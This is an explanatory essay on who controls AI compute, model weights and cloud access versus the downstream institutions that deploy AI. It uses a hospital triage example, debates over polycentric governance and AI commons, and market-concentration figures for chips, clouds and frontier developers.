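# Governing concentrated control of AI compute, model weights and cloud access

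## What is upstream in AI, what is downstream, and who can change what?

A few companies make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a few companies, some of them the same, own the computers that run them. Hospitals, courts, insurers, schools and government offices use these models in their work and are responsible for the results. Anyone who wants rules for AI has to decide which of these two groups the rules should apply to. That depends on what an AI model is, where it runs, and which company can change it there.

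### How developers train a model and how customers reach it

A general-purpose AI model is software that has learned patterns from a very large amount of data and can do many kinds of task, such as summarising a letter or writing computer code. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Nearly all of them are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight.

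The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train a model's weights. In pre-training, they show the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training software adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalise those they do not. Post-training takes less computing power, and developers can use it to teach a model to refuse, say, a request for help with a chemical weapon. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

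The finished weights are data that anyone with access can copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, or change it by training it further. Training a model and running it, which engineers call inference, both use compute, meaning computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Few organisations own compute on the scale of a data centre. Most rent it from cloud providers, which also host other companies' models and software. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties to AI supply chains, nearly all uses of AI depend on services such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

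Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them. Other developers keep the weights and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program can send requests to another. The customer's software sends a question over the internet to machines run by the developer or a cloud provider, which send back an answer. The customer never holds the model, so every answer depends on the owner's continuing consent.

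A developer also adds other software to a model before selling it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Developers often add a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers. A developer can therefore change how a product behaves without altering the weights.

### Five layers, and companies in several of them

Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the industry into four layers. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs most of those used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their smallest features. The second layer is cloud computing, and the third is models, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The fourth is applications, the programs people see on their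 screens. For governance, it makes sense to add a fifth layer, the institutions that use the applications on other people, such as patients, defendants, pupils and claimants.

"Upstream" and "downstream" describe positions in this sequence. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The same firm can be upstream of one partner and downstream of another. Cen and colleagues extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and scored organisations by their place in the flow of supplies. TSMC ranked furthest upstream, followed by other suppliers of chips and computing capacity. US federal agencies, the US military, and companies such as Uber and Salesforce were near the other end. The search began from 36 model developers and missed private deals,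 so the exact ranks deserve little weight, but the overall direction is hard to dispute.

The upstream layer here means chips, clouds and frontier models, plus the tests and danger thresholds that companies or governments apply before anyone else uses a model. Downstream institutions are those that govern AI where people use it, such as hospitals, courts, insurers, professional bodies and public buyers. Software firms that build applications come between the two.

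One company often occupies several layers of the AI stack. Google designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three large clouds, trains frontier models and sells applications built on them. Microsoft runs another of those clouds, designs chips, has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. The rocket company SpaceX bought the model developer xAI in February 2026, less than a year after xAI had bought the social network X. A customer that changes supplier at one layer may therefore still depend on the same company at another. Customers may also be buying from a rival, since a developer that sells API access can launch an application that competes with its customers' own.

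### A hospital buys a triage tool

Suppose a hospital receives thousands of patient messages a week and buys a tool to sort them by urgency. The software firm that sells the tool has not trained a model of its own. The tool adds written instructions, called a prompt, to each message and sends both to a frontier model hosted by a cloud provider. It then turns the model's answer into a red, yellow or green flag. A doctor reads the flagged messages and decides what to do.

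Hospitals already use arrangements like this. Boston Children's Hospital gives its staff an internal assistant that runs on Microsoft Azure and reaches OpenAI's models through an API, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, is a closer match. It built a tool that checks clinicians' notes for errors during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used.

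In the Nairobi case, Penda's quality team and the vendor of its medical records software wrote the prompt, put Kenyan clinical guidelines into it, and tuned the examples of when the model should raise a red alert. They toned down the alerts for incomplete patient histories, which were going off too often, and made sure that missing vital signs would trigger an alert. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they made every final decision. Penda also picked the model from those that developers had put on sale. It preferred a quick one to the slower "reasoning" models because late advice was no use to a clinician.

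Control over the imagined triage tool divides up as follows.

| What can change | Who can change it | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer | Nothing directly |
| Safety settings | The developer; the cloud provider and software firm can add filters | Report problems to the software firm |
| Model version | The developer and cloud provider set end dates; the software firm picks among versions on sale | Ask for notice and time to retest |
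| Price | The developer, cloud provider and software firm, each for its own part | Bargain with the software firm |
| Countries served | The developer and cloud provider, within limits set by governments | Look for another product |
| The tool's instructions | The software firm, often with the hospital | Help to write and test them |
| The doctor's final check | The hospital | Decide who checks, and how |

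The hospital's lack of control is clearest in the model version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public schedule, commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. Amazon's cloud and the Google-managed version of the service have their own timetables, so a model's retirement date can depend on where the customer rents it. Microsoft grants no extensions on the models it hosts. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it automatically moved customers on its standard service to GPT-5.1. Customers could upgrade earlier, wait for the deadline, or refuse the upgrade and lose the service at retirement. A hospital tool that relied on one of those versions could have switched models without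 any action by the hospital.

Such a swap matters in medicine because two versions can answer the same message differently. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, advises laboratories to record the exact version they validated and to reassess performance after any substantive update. It lists changes to safety mechanisms among the causes of altered answers. In triage, where patients write about overdoses and self-harm, a stricter filter might block the messages a doctor most needs to see. Providers can also remove API settings. Anthropic removed "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into an answer, from the API version of 21 October 2026, and recommends that customers guide the model through the prompt instead.

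Price and geography follow the same pattern. Cen and colleagues note that whoever controls scarce resources at the top of the chain can set prices, and the software firm must either absorb a price rise or pass it on. Microsoft does not offer every model in every region, and it can turn away new customers in a region to protect service for existing ones. If the law requires the hospital to keep patient data inside the country, the hospital cannot use a model on that data unless the model is available in local data centres.

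The hospital still controls some of the instructions and all of the doctor's check. The check gives it real power but takes a lot of doctors' time. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested triage tools, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,000 messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians had judged each message, and about 8% described a hazard. The study's standard for working without a physician was to catch 80% of the hazards and correctly pass 80% of the harmless messages, and no tool or combination of tools met it. The study also set a looser target for use with a clinician reviewing the flags. The most sensitive arrangement that met this target caught 94% of hazards but flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages, so the doctor would still have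 to read nearly all of them. Developers have since released stronger models, but a hospital can learn whether they do better on its own patients only by testing them, and it has to test again when the version changes. It can do this fairly quickly if it has kept a set of messages with physicians' verdicts. Otherwise it must first create one, possibly with a 60-day deadline.

The hospital is still accountable for the outcome. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of AI in cancer treatment planning, states the usual medical position that the treating team reviews every recommendation and keeps clinical accountability. Lawyers may come to divide responsibility differently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that liability for a failure in one layer can fall on whoever controls that layer, and that naming a hospital as owner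 of the deployed system does not by itself make it responsible for parts it cannot control. That would be fairer to the hospital, but liability settles who pays after an injury, and the hospital would still be unable to stop the change that caused the injury.

### Execution and legitimacy

This split can be described in terms of execution and legitimacy. Execution is the work AI systems do, and so the power of whoever can run, change or stop them. In the example, the developer and the cloud provider hold most of that power. Legitimacy is the accepted right to decide, which depends on answering to the people affected. The hospital has a good claim to legitimacy because patients can complain to it and sue it, and a licensing body can discipline its doctors. Those patients have no comparable power over the company that trained the model.

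The terms "upstream" and "downstream" come from a reader's comment on the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay in favour of governing AI through the professions and institutions that use it. The reader objected that compute, weights, cloud access, APIs, benchmarks and security thresholds are all upstream of those bodies. The reader said it remained open "whether legitimacy can be rebuilt downstream while execution consolidates upstream". In other words, a few companies control how the most capable AI is made and run, while the institutions that must answer for its use mostly have no say over either. Can anyone govern that control, and how?

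### Four ways to reach upstream

**Law** can bind a developer whether or not any customer asks. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give certain users information about the models. It also requires providers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm to test them and secure them against attack. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers it sensible to start with the companies that build the underlying models, because they have the resources to act. Firms that adapt a model often know too little about it to find or fix the risks they introduce, but the original developer cannot foresee every adaptation. Documentation of the kind the Act requires would help the triage tool's maker test its product, but would not give the hospital a say in when a model is retired.

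**Contract** binds only the parties who sign. The hospital signs with the software firm, and the firm signs with the cloud provider or the developer, so the hospital can't expect a firmer promise about the model than the firm has obtained. Large customers can get some protection, including "version pinning", which fixes a product to one dated version of a model, and compensation for certain losses. The security blog Unmitigated Risk's *You’re Not Outsourcing Infrastructure. You’re Outsourcing Capability* points out that a provider can promise by contract not to change the model without notice, whereas ownership removes the provider's ability to change it. Microsoft, for example, refuses to extend retirement dates, and a software firm cannot pin a version that its host has switched off.

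**Market pressure** requires buyers who can refuse or leave, but not the developer's agreement. Penda could replace GPT-4o fairly easily because its tool uses a general model and a written prompt, with no specially trained weights. Threatening to leave gives a buyer leverage if a good alternative exists and the buyer is large enough for its loss to matter to the developer, and few hospitals are that large. Insurers, professional bodies and public buyers might together have countervailing power, the ability to make a strong company accept terms it did not choose, though how much they can compel differs from one body to the next.

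**Ownership** means holding the thing itself. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its own machines. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, which tests models on medical questions in Swedish, suggests this as one way to reduce the risk from unexplained updates. The hospital would then decide when to change versions, but it would have to find the chips and staff, and it would fall behind if closed models improved faster. It could also take on new legal duties, because the AI Act treats a downstream body that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider. The other route is to buy a stake in a developer. ASML paid €1.3 billion for roughly 11% of Mistral in September 2025 and received an advisory seat on its strategic committee, which falls well short of control over the weights.

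## Why entrust AI governance to downstream institutions, and what does that leave out?

The hospital in the triage example must answer for its patients, yet it has little say over the model that sorts their messages. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress who focuses on AI and energy, would still leave most AI governance to institutions like that hospital. Chalmers makes the case in the Cosmos Institute essay without numbering the premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

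1. The knowledge needed to govern AI in a field comes from using AI in that field. Oncologists find out what a tool gets wrong in cancer care by working with it, and a central regulator cannot have that knowledge beforehand.
2. People who use something and bear the consequences make better rules for it than outsiders do.
3. Several overlapping authorities are safer than one, because the others can still act when one fails.
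4. The great majority of questions about governing AI concern its use in particular fields.
5. So most AI governance belongs with bodies rooted in those fields, such as professional associations, universities, insurers, public buyers and open-source communities.

Chalmers also thinks that the combined pressure from downstream institutions forces AI developers to meet demands they did not set. A licensing board could withhold certification from clinics that rely on a tool it considers dangerous. Insurers could charge more for malpractice cover when clinicians ignore their profession's norms, and a public buyer could turn down a system that falls short of a profession's standard. None of these measures needs a new law. But Chalmers's claim could be false even if all five statements above are true. For example, oncologists might write excellent rules for cancer software without affecting how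 anyone trains a model.

Chalmers's argument relies heavily on premise 4 but offers no count to support it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a mapping project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that regulators already concentrate on deployment, operation and monitoring, the late stages of an AI system's life. Rules therefore often arrive after a developer's design choices have spread and become hard to undo. The mapping doesn't show where the problems are, but it gives some reason to doubt that use is the neglected stage.

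### Tocqueville, Madison and Ostrom

Premise 3 is the oldest part of the argument. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, noticed that Americans readily formed associations, whether commercial, religious or frivolous. Each had a limited purpose, and none claimed authority over a member's whole life. Someone who fell out with one could turn to another. Tocqueville expected that without these associations the state would take over their role, with a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". He also thought that a small self-governing community could be unfree, because neighbours press one another to conform. Chalmers agrees with him on both points and so prefers many partial authorities to a single local one.

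James Madison described the mechanism in *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay supporting the proposed US constitution, where he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". If power is divided among several offices, the people who hold them will defend their own share against the rest. But Madison added that they need the constitutional means to resist each other as well as a personal motive. This condition matters for AI because a medical association, for example, may have a strong motive to resist a developer but has no veto over the developer's decisions.

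The evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes mainly from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, since each gains the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. People usually concluded that a state or a private owner had to take over. Ostrom and her colleagues reviewed more than 500 case studies of shared resources and found many groups that had managed well without either. In one comparison, 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well, a higher share than among government-run systems.

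Ostrom first looked for particular rules that worked everywhere and gave up, because successful groups used such different ones. The lasting systems instead shared more general features. They had clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and rules that suited local conditions and matched what people took to what they contributed. Most of those affected could help change the rules. Monitors were users or answered to users, penalties started small and grew with repeated violations, and disputes went to a cheap local forum. Governments accepted the users' right to organise. Where a resource belonged to a larger system, governance came in layers, which Ostrom called nested enterprises. In a later review of over 100 studies that had checked these principles, about two-thirds supported them.

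Ostrom called the wider arrangement polycentric governance, meaning many centres of decision that are formally independent of one another. Her team studied American police in the 1970s and found no large central department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But they also found that efficiency was higher where only a few producers supplied support services such as radio communication and crime laboratories. These findings are good evidence for having many bodies serve the public directly, but we can learn little from them about what those bodies can do when a supplier becomes more powerful than they are.

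Chalmers's example of nested enterprises is irrigation in eastern Spain. Around Valencia, farmers' associations divide the water in each canal and check that members take only their share. A higher body, the Tribunal de las Aguas, is a water court that settles disputes between communities. It has met every week for hundreds of years, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Elinor Ostrom did not solve the Tragedy of the Commons*. The court sets ground rules and lets the farmers manage the canals. In the AI version, an oncologists' association would govern AI cancer tools, and a state would handle the few matters too large for any profession.

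The example now looks somewhat weaker. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, compares Ostrom's account with research published since the 1980s and calls for an update, and historians have found that some of the eight features were at times missing from the Valencian system. The Adam Smith Institute itself says that mutual agreement works only in some times and places. Peter Levine, who writes on civic life, points out that the irrigated farmland is vanishing because farmers do better by leaving it. The rules for sharing water cannot prevent this. A profession could likewise maintain its rules for AI and still lose control if the work moved to services outside its jurisdiction.

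### Two concessions and a reader's reply

Chalmers concedes that securing frontier model weights and setting thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities require states or agreements between states. An oncologist's experience, for example, doesn't help in deciding how well a company must guard its weights against theft. Chalmers's larger concession is that no number of checks on deployment can change the fact that a handful of companies control the most powerful models.

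The comment under the Cosmos Institute essay that supplied the terms "upstream" and "downstream" addresses this second concession. The commenter likes the move from "community governance" to institutions with expertise in a field, but doubts that it fully solves concentration in production and asks whether legitimacy can still be rebuilt downstream. The comment is a few lines long and offers no evidence, but it identifies the gap between Chalmers's two claims. If downstream bodies cannot reduce the concentration, they have to exercise countervailing power while it lasts, and each customer, insurer or licensing board must win its terms from a company as strong as before.

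### Can users govern a developer as irrigators govern a canal?

Ostrom's cases concern common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. It is hard to keep people out of them, and whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest. Fishers in a bay therefore have a reason to watch one another, and they can usually see who is out fishing. By contrast, the developer of a frontier model behind an API can shut out a customer by cancelling its account, and one hospital's use of the model barely reduces what is available to another, except when computing capacity runs short. Ostrom classed such goods separately, as toll goods, and gave theatres and private clubs as examples.

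Her work with Edella Schlager on property rights makes the difference more exact by splitting ownership into five rights: to enter a resource, to take from it, to manage it, to exclude others from it, and to sell or lease any of these rights. An API customer has the first two for as long as the developer and the cloud provider allow, and the developer keeps the other three. In all the self-organised systems Ostrom's team analysed, the users had made rules about who could use the resource and had ways to monitor compliance and punish those who broke the rules.

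Monitoring is also difficult because a hospital can see a model's answers but not its training. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, notes that companies in a published index of developers' transparency scored worst on the upstream items, such as data, data labour and computing power. Hospitals could do better by acting together. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people who could not communicate overused a shared resource, and letting them talk reduced the damage. Hospitals that compared test results for each new version of a model would learn things about it that no single hospital could, though they would still be judging it from the outside.

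Chalmers has a good answer to most of this. Oncologists only have to govern cancer care, not the model, and Ostrom's conditions hold fairly well there. Oncologists see one another's work, they share a reputation that a careless colleague can damage, and a licensing board can exclude any of them. I expect rules made this way to improve the use of AI in medicine, but whoever owns the model would still set the price and decide when to withdraw access.

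### Do professions have the right motives, and can they afford to refuse?

Another commenter on the essay doubts that practitioners deserve so much deference. Ostrom's fishers wanted fish but also wanted the fishery to last. Taxi drivers asked whether driverless cars are safe may call them unsafe when they mean that the cars will take their jobs. Doctors and lawyers are open to the same suspicion. A medical association is an organised minority of licensed professionals. This is awkward for Chalmers, who criticises citizens' forums on AI because organised minorities can capture them.

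The best reply, from Tocqueville and Madison, is that no profession should have the last word. An association that bans a useful tool to protect its members' income will meet resistance from hospitals that want to save money, insurers that have seen the claims data and patients who want better care. Such a ban could harm patients, as the fall in clinicians' errors at the Nairobi clinics suggests. But the reply depends on the other bodies having their own sources of judgment. If the insurer and the hospital both take their advice from the association, it in effect decides for all three. Asking a profession to publish the tests behind a refusal would help outsiders tell whether the refusal reflects a safety finding or protects jobs.

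Another commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay raises the opposite problem, that institutions give way too easily. They push back, the commenter writes, "when the people inside them can survive refusal". A board or procurement office that expects retaliation or lost business will pass the developer's terms on to everyone else and present this as governance. Pressure can also come from sources other than the developer. The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* describes schools, health services and government offices under "immense pressure" to adopt AI despite persuasive arguments against it. A procurement officer who resists that pressure risks a conflict with superiors.

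Some of the institutions Chalmers lists can refuse at less risk than others. Insurers charge more for risky tools as part of their ordinary business. A licensing board with legal powers and a secure income can refuse a product at less risk than a clinic that needs it next month. Institutions that refuse together are also harder to punish than one that refuses alone. These protections mostly come from statute, public funding or permission to act jointly, so downstream institutions may need more help from legislatures than Chalmers suggests.

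### What if AI takes away the practitioner's advantage?

Premise 1 goes back to a famous argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made in 1945. He argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a volume of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what follows if AI can collect that knowledge and process it centrally.

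The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. The parties first settle who owns the shops. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and they divide the proceeds according to what each adds to the partnerships they could form. A manager who owns the shop has a fallback if talks with headquarters break down, and so more reason to make the effort. If managers cannot pass on their knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning the shops, and local ownership produces more in total, as Hayek concluded.

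Now suppose AI turns that knowledge into data that headquarters can hold. Let λ be the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both shops together, and let α be the share of the value of effort that a manager could obtain alone. Measured against the value of effort in a partnership between headquarters and one shop, central ownership adds λ/6 to a manager's incentive, and local ownership adds 1/6 + α/2. Headquarters' own incentive is stronger under central ownership in any case. Central ownership therefore produces more whenever

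λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get half the value alone, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5 to guarantee that central ownership is better. Any gain from coordination is enough if the manager could get nothing alone.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then limit how much headquarters can handle. With N similar shops, of which it can process K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

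With ten shops and α = 0.5, the threshold is about 3.2 if headquarters can process five shops and about 1.6 if it can process all ten. Better AI raises K, which makes central control easier to justify.

Their evidence is suggestive. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system that set when each store mixed dough and gave out free samples, and a founder of the company said it had removed decisions from the stores. The four largest US retailers' share of their sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this happened with ordinary information technology, and retail chains had other reasons to grow, so the evidence supports the direction of the argument more strongly than it supports a forecast for medicine.

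Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep control local. Practitioners may keep an advantage in rare cases for which little data exists, though the economists expect that advantage to shrink. Local control may also become workable where it was not before if local managers gain access to what headquarters knows. A hospital that runs an open-weight model would be in a similar position. Professional licensing and rules that require a human decision can also keep authority local, and people may want a human judge or therapist.

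The last two do not depend on the practitioner knowing more than the machine, and they point to the best defence of Chalmers's conclusion. A developer might one day know more about cancer care than any oncologist, and patients would still have reason to want the decision made by someone they can question, sue or have struck off. The case for downstream institutions then rests on accountability, and premise 1 adds support that may not last. In the model, a manager's knowledge gives them bargaining power only while headquarters needs them to supply it. Hospitals that hand over their records and corrections without conditions may therefore be giving away one of the few things a developer needs from them.

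### The rival view: change the owners or the technology

In the essay, Chalmers argues against people who share his worry about concentration but reject his remedy. He traces their ideas to the nineteenth-century anarchists Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Peter Kropotkin, who expected concentrated power to reproduce itself even under a workers' government. Later writers extended this suspicion to machines. Lewis Mumford thought some large technical systems inherently subordinate people. Ivan Illich observed that cars reshape cities until walking becomes impossible, and proposed a speed limit of 15 miles per hour. Murray Bookchin added a political programme of federated local assemblies.

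Chalmers identifies the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Algorithmic Justice League as heirs of this tradition. On his account, they want the communities that AI affects to have authority over it, to own computing infrastructure and to run small models built for particular tasks. They would not build some systems, such as facial recognition, at all. DAIR has paid data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their own working conditions, on the theory that these workers know things about the industry that a distant researcher does not.

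AI Now's own position fits this description only in part. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024), Myers West argues that a few firms control the clouds, data and labour behind AI and have also shaped what researchers study and what counts as progress. Myers West proposes effective national enforcement and coordinated global governance, which is very different from a federation of communes. Myers West also says that companies exploit fragmented regulation by creating their own forums for setting standards, which directly challenges premise 3. Many authorities can check a company if each has some power over it, but the company can also play them off against one another.

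The fullest case for changing the technology is in an older paper, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). It objects to a research programme that measures machines by whether they beat humans, prizes machines that work without humans, and puts money and decisions in the hands of a small group of engineers. It argues that the first two features lead to the third, because progress towards machines that work without people means putting in more resources and involving fewer people. Its example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment, through OpenAI, in a model developed by about 150 staff. The paper would redirect research and funding towards tools that complement people and let them take part in setting goals, and it cites Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy.

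Siddarth and colleagues argue that ethics rules and redistribution are useful but cannot fix the underlying problem, just as a more diverse aristocracy would not have fixed the injustice of pre-revolutionary France. They would presumably say the same of Chalmers's professional bodies. The paper's weakness is its confidence that general-purpose systems are an unproductive goal, since the Nairobi clinics reduced errors by using a general-purpose model. The same trial better supports AI Now's complaint that the benefits of AI are "overstated and underproven", because patients did not report significantly better recoveries.

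Chalmers's objections to this camp are mostly practical. It is often unclear which community should decide and who draws its boundaries. The people who attend participatory sessions tend to be activists, academics and participation professionals. Somebody has to pay for the computers, set technical standards, settle disputes over data and protect small projects from richer competitors. Karl Marx made a similar argument against Proudhon, that new owners cannot decentralise production if the production process needs to be centralised. Chalmers also says that these critics ignore public goods that large models could produce, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

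The charge of neglect fails against Siddarth and colleagues, who hold up AlphaFold as a model of what AI should be because it does something people are bad at and helps medical researchers do their own work. AlphaFold did, however, come from one of the corporate laboratories they criticise. Advocates recognise the problem of unrepresentative participation. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026), a study of participatory AI projects, includes the question of whether participants are "consulted without power". One reader of the essay objected that Chalmers had grouped several organisations and scholars together. Another replied that DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, co-wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", and the first reader accepted that connection.

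Chalmers sets Ostrom against the anarchists, but Garrido-Merchán treats her polycentric governance as a descendant of Proudhon's federations and finds forerunners of her work in Kropotkin and Bookchin. Both camps prefer rules made by the people who live under them, but they disagree about ownership. Chalmers leaves the models with the companies and increases the number of bodies that make demands on them, whereas a commons gives its members joint control of the resource.

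### Where the commons runs short of compute

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy sorts AI commons by what they share (data, compute, models, knowledge or energy) and by which of Ostrom's eight principles they satisfy. It gives the rival view more institutional detail than Chalmers allows. A data cooperative, for instance, has members and voting rules, so it is clear who belongs to the community. The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* (2025) describes two self-governing groups that produce AI models. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that began as an online chat server, reproduced leading models in the open. Prime Intellect pools chips from contributors around the world and lets them vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Such voting risks capture by the largest holders, as Garrido-Merchán acknowledges.

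Compute is the hardest layer of AI to share. One group's use of a chip keeps another from using it, and the owner can easily measure that use and cut it off. Garrido-Merchán calls the result a compute bottleneck, in which even a very well-run data cooperative or open-model project can still depend on computers that only a few organisations control. A project that shares one layer can also be controlled through the others. If a community contributes data and chips to a model and a company then closes off the weights, the company controls a model that the community helped build.

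The United States and the European Union both have programmes that supply the missing computers. Garrido-Merchán counts them as only partly commons, because administrators decide who is eligible and how much machine time they get. The programmes widen access without giving users control. BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters, is the taxonomy's leading example of a collectively built model. Its contributors organised the research, documented the model and chose the licence, but they too depended on a public body, which granted them time on a national supercomputer to train it.

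## How concentrated is the upstream layer, and do openly released weights loosen it?

BLOOM's contributors governed their own model but had to ask a public body for the computers to train it. That kind of dependence matters more when there are few suppliers, and the number of suppliers varies greatly between layers. Published shares are based on different measures, such as revenue, chips shipped or chips owned, and some of the best-known figures are out of date.

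### Chips and the machines that print them

Concentration is greatest at the start of the supply chain. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits using 13.5-nanometre light. ASML says that only it has this technology, and Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, puts ASML's share of EUV machines at 100%.

TSMC, which buys those machines, took a record 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to an estimate by the Taipei research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include chips for phones and household electronics, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips. But TSMC makes most of Nvidia's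 processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, so a buyer who leaves Nvidia often still depends on TSMC.

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on which chips are counted and how. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) puts its share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) at 90% in 2023, citing the economists Gambacorta and Shreeti. That figure excludes Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do much of the same work but are not GPUs. The research group Epoch AI instead counts the computing power of all the main AI chips. For April to June 2026, it estimates that Nvidia shipped 62.5%, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and Huawei 3.2%, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty, partly because it has to use shipments for some companies and deliveries for others.

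### Clouds and the ownership of compute

Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had 26% of the world's cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Over a year, Amazon's share fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

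The three companies' combined 61% is well below the 74% often cited in policy papers. The 74% figure, also from Gambacorta and Shreeti, describes 2023 and may cover a narrower market. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) puts the three companies' share in early 2026 at 63% of all cloud infrastructure revenue but 67% of public cloud, which excludes private clouds hosted for single customers. Some of the apparent fall since 2023 could therefore come from a change of definition.

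Newcomers have taken some of the revenue. CoreWeave, one of several "neoclouds" that mainly rent out AI chips, has 2%, and SpaceX, which launched cloud services in 2026, already has about 3%. But Synergy also counts model developers as cloud providers when they sell access through their own platforms, and it gives Anthropic 2%. A customer who buys Claude directly from Anthropic adds to Anthropic's share even if the model runs on Amazon's chips.

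Figures for who owns the chips avoid this problem. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. The estimates draw on company disclosures and outside analysts, and they convert each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s by its rated speed, which can differ from its speed in real work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that some of the data centres it assigns to a technology company may partly belong to outside investors. These problems seriously limit the precision of the estimates, but the errors would have to be very large to overturn the finding that five companies own most of the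 hardware.

### Developers and their paying customers

Frontier developers are more evenly matched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives middle estimates of the compute five of them used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used more. If Google's roughly 5 million H100 equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, these five developers together used about 30% of it.

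Paid use is harder to measure. A common claim is that three providers account for 88% of API use by US enterprises. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) credits this number to a 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Menlo has an interest in the result because it is a large investor in Anthropic. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote *Open-weight AI*, leads AI governance at Reflection, which develops open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to call the closed providers too powerful.

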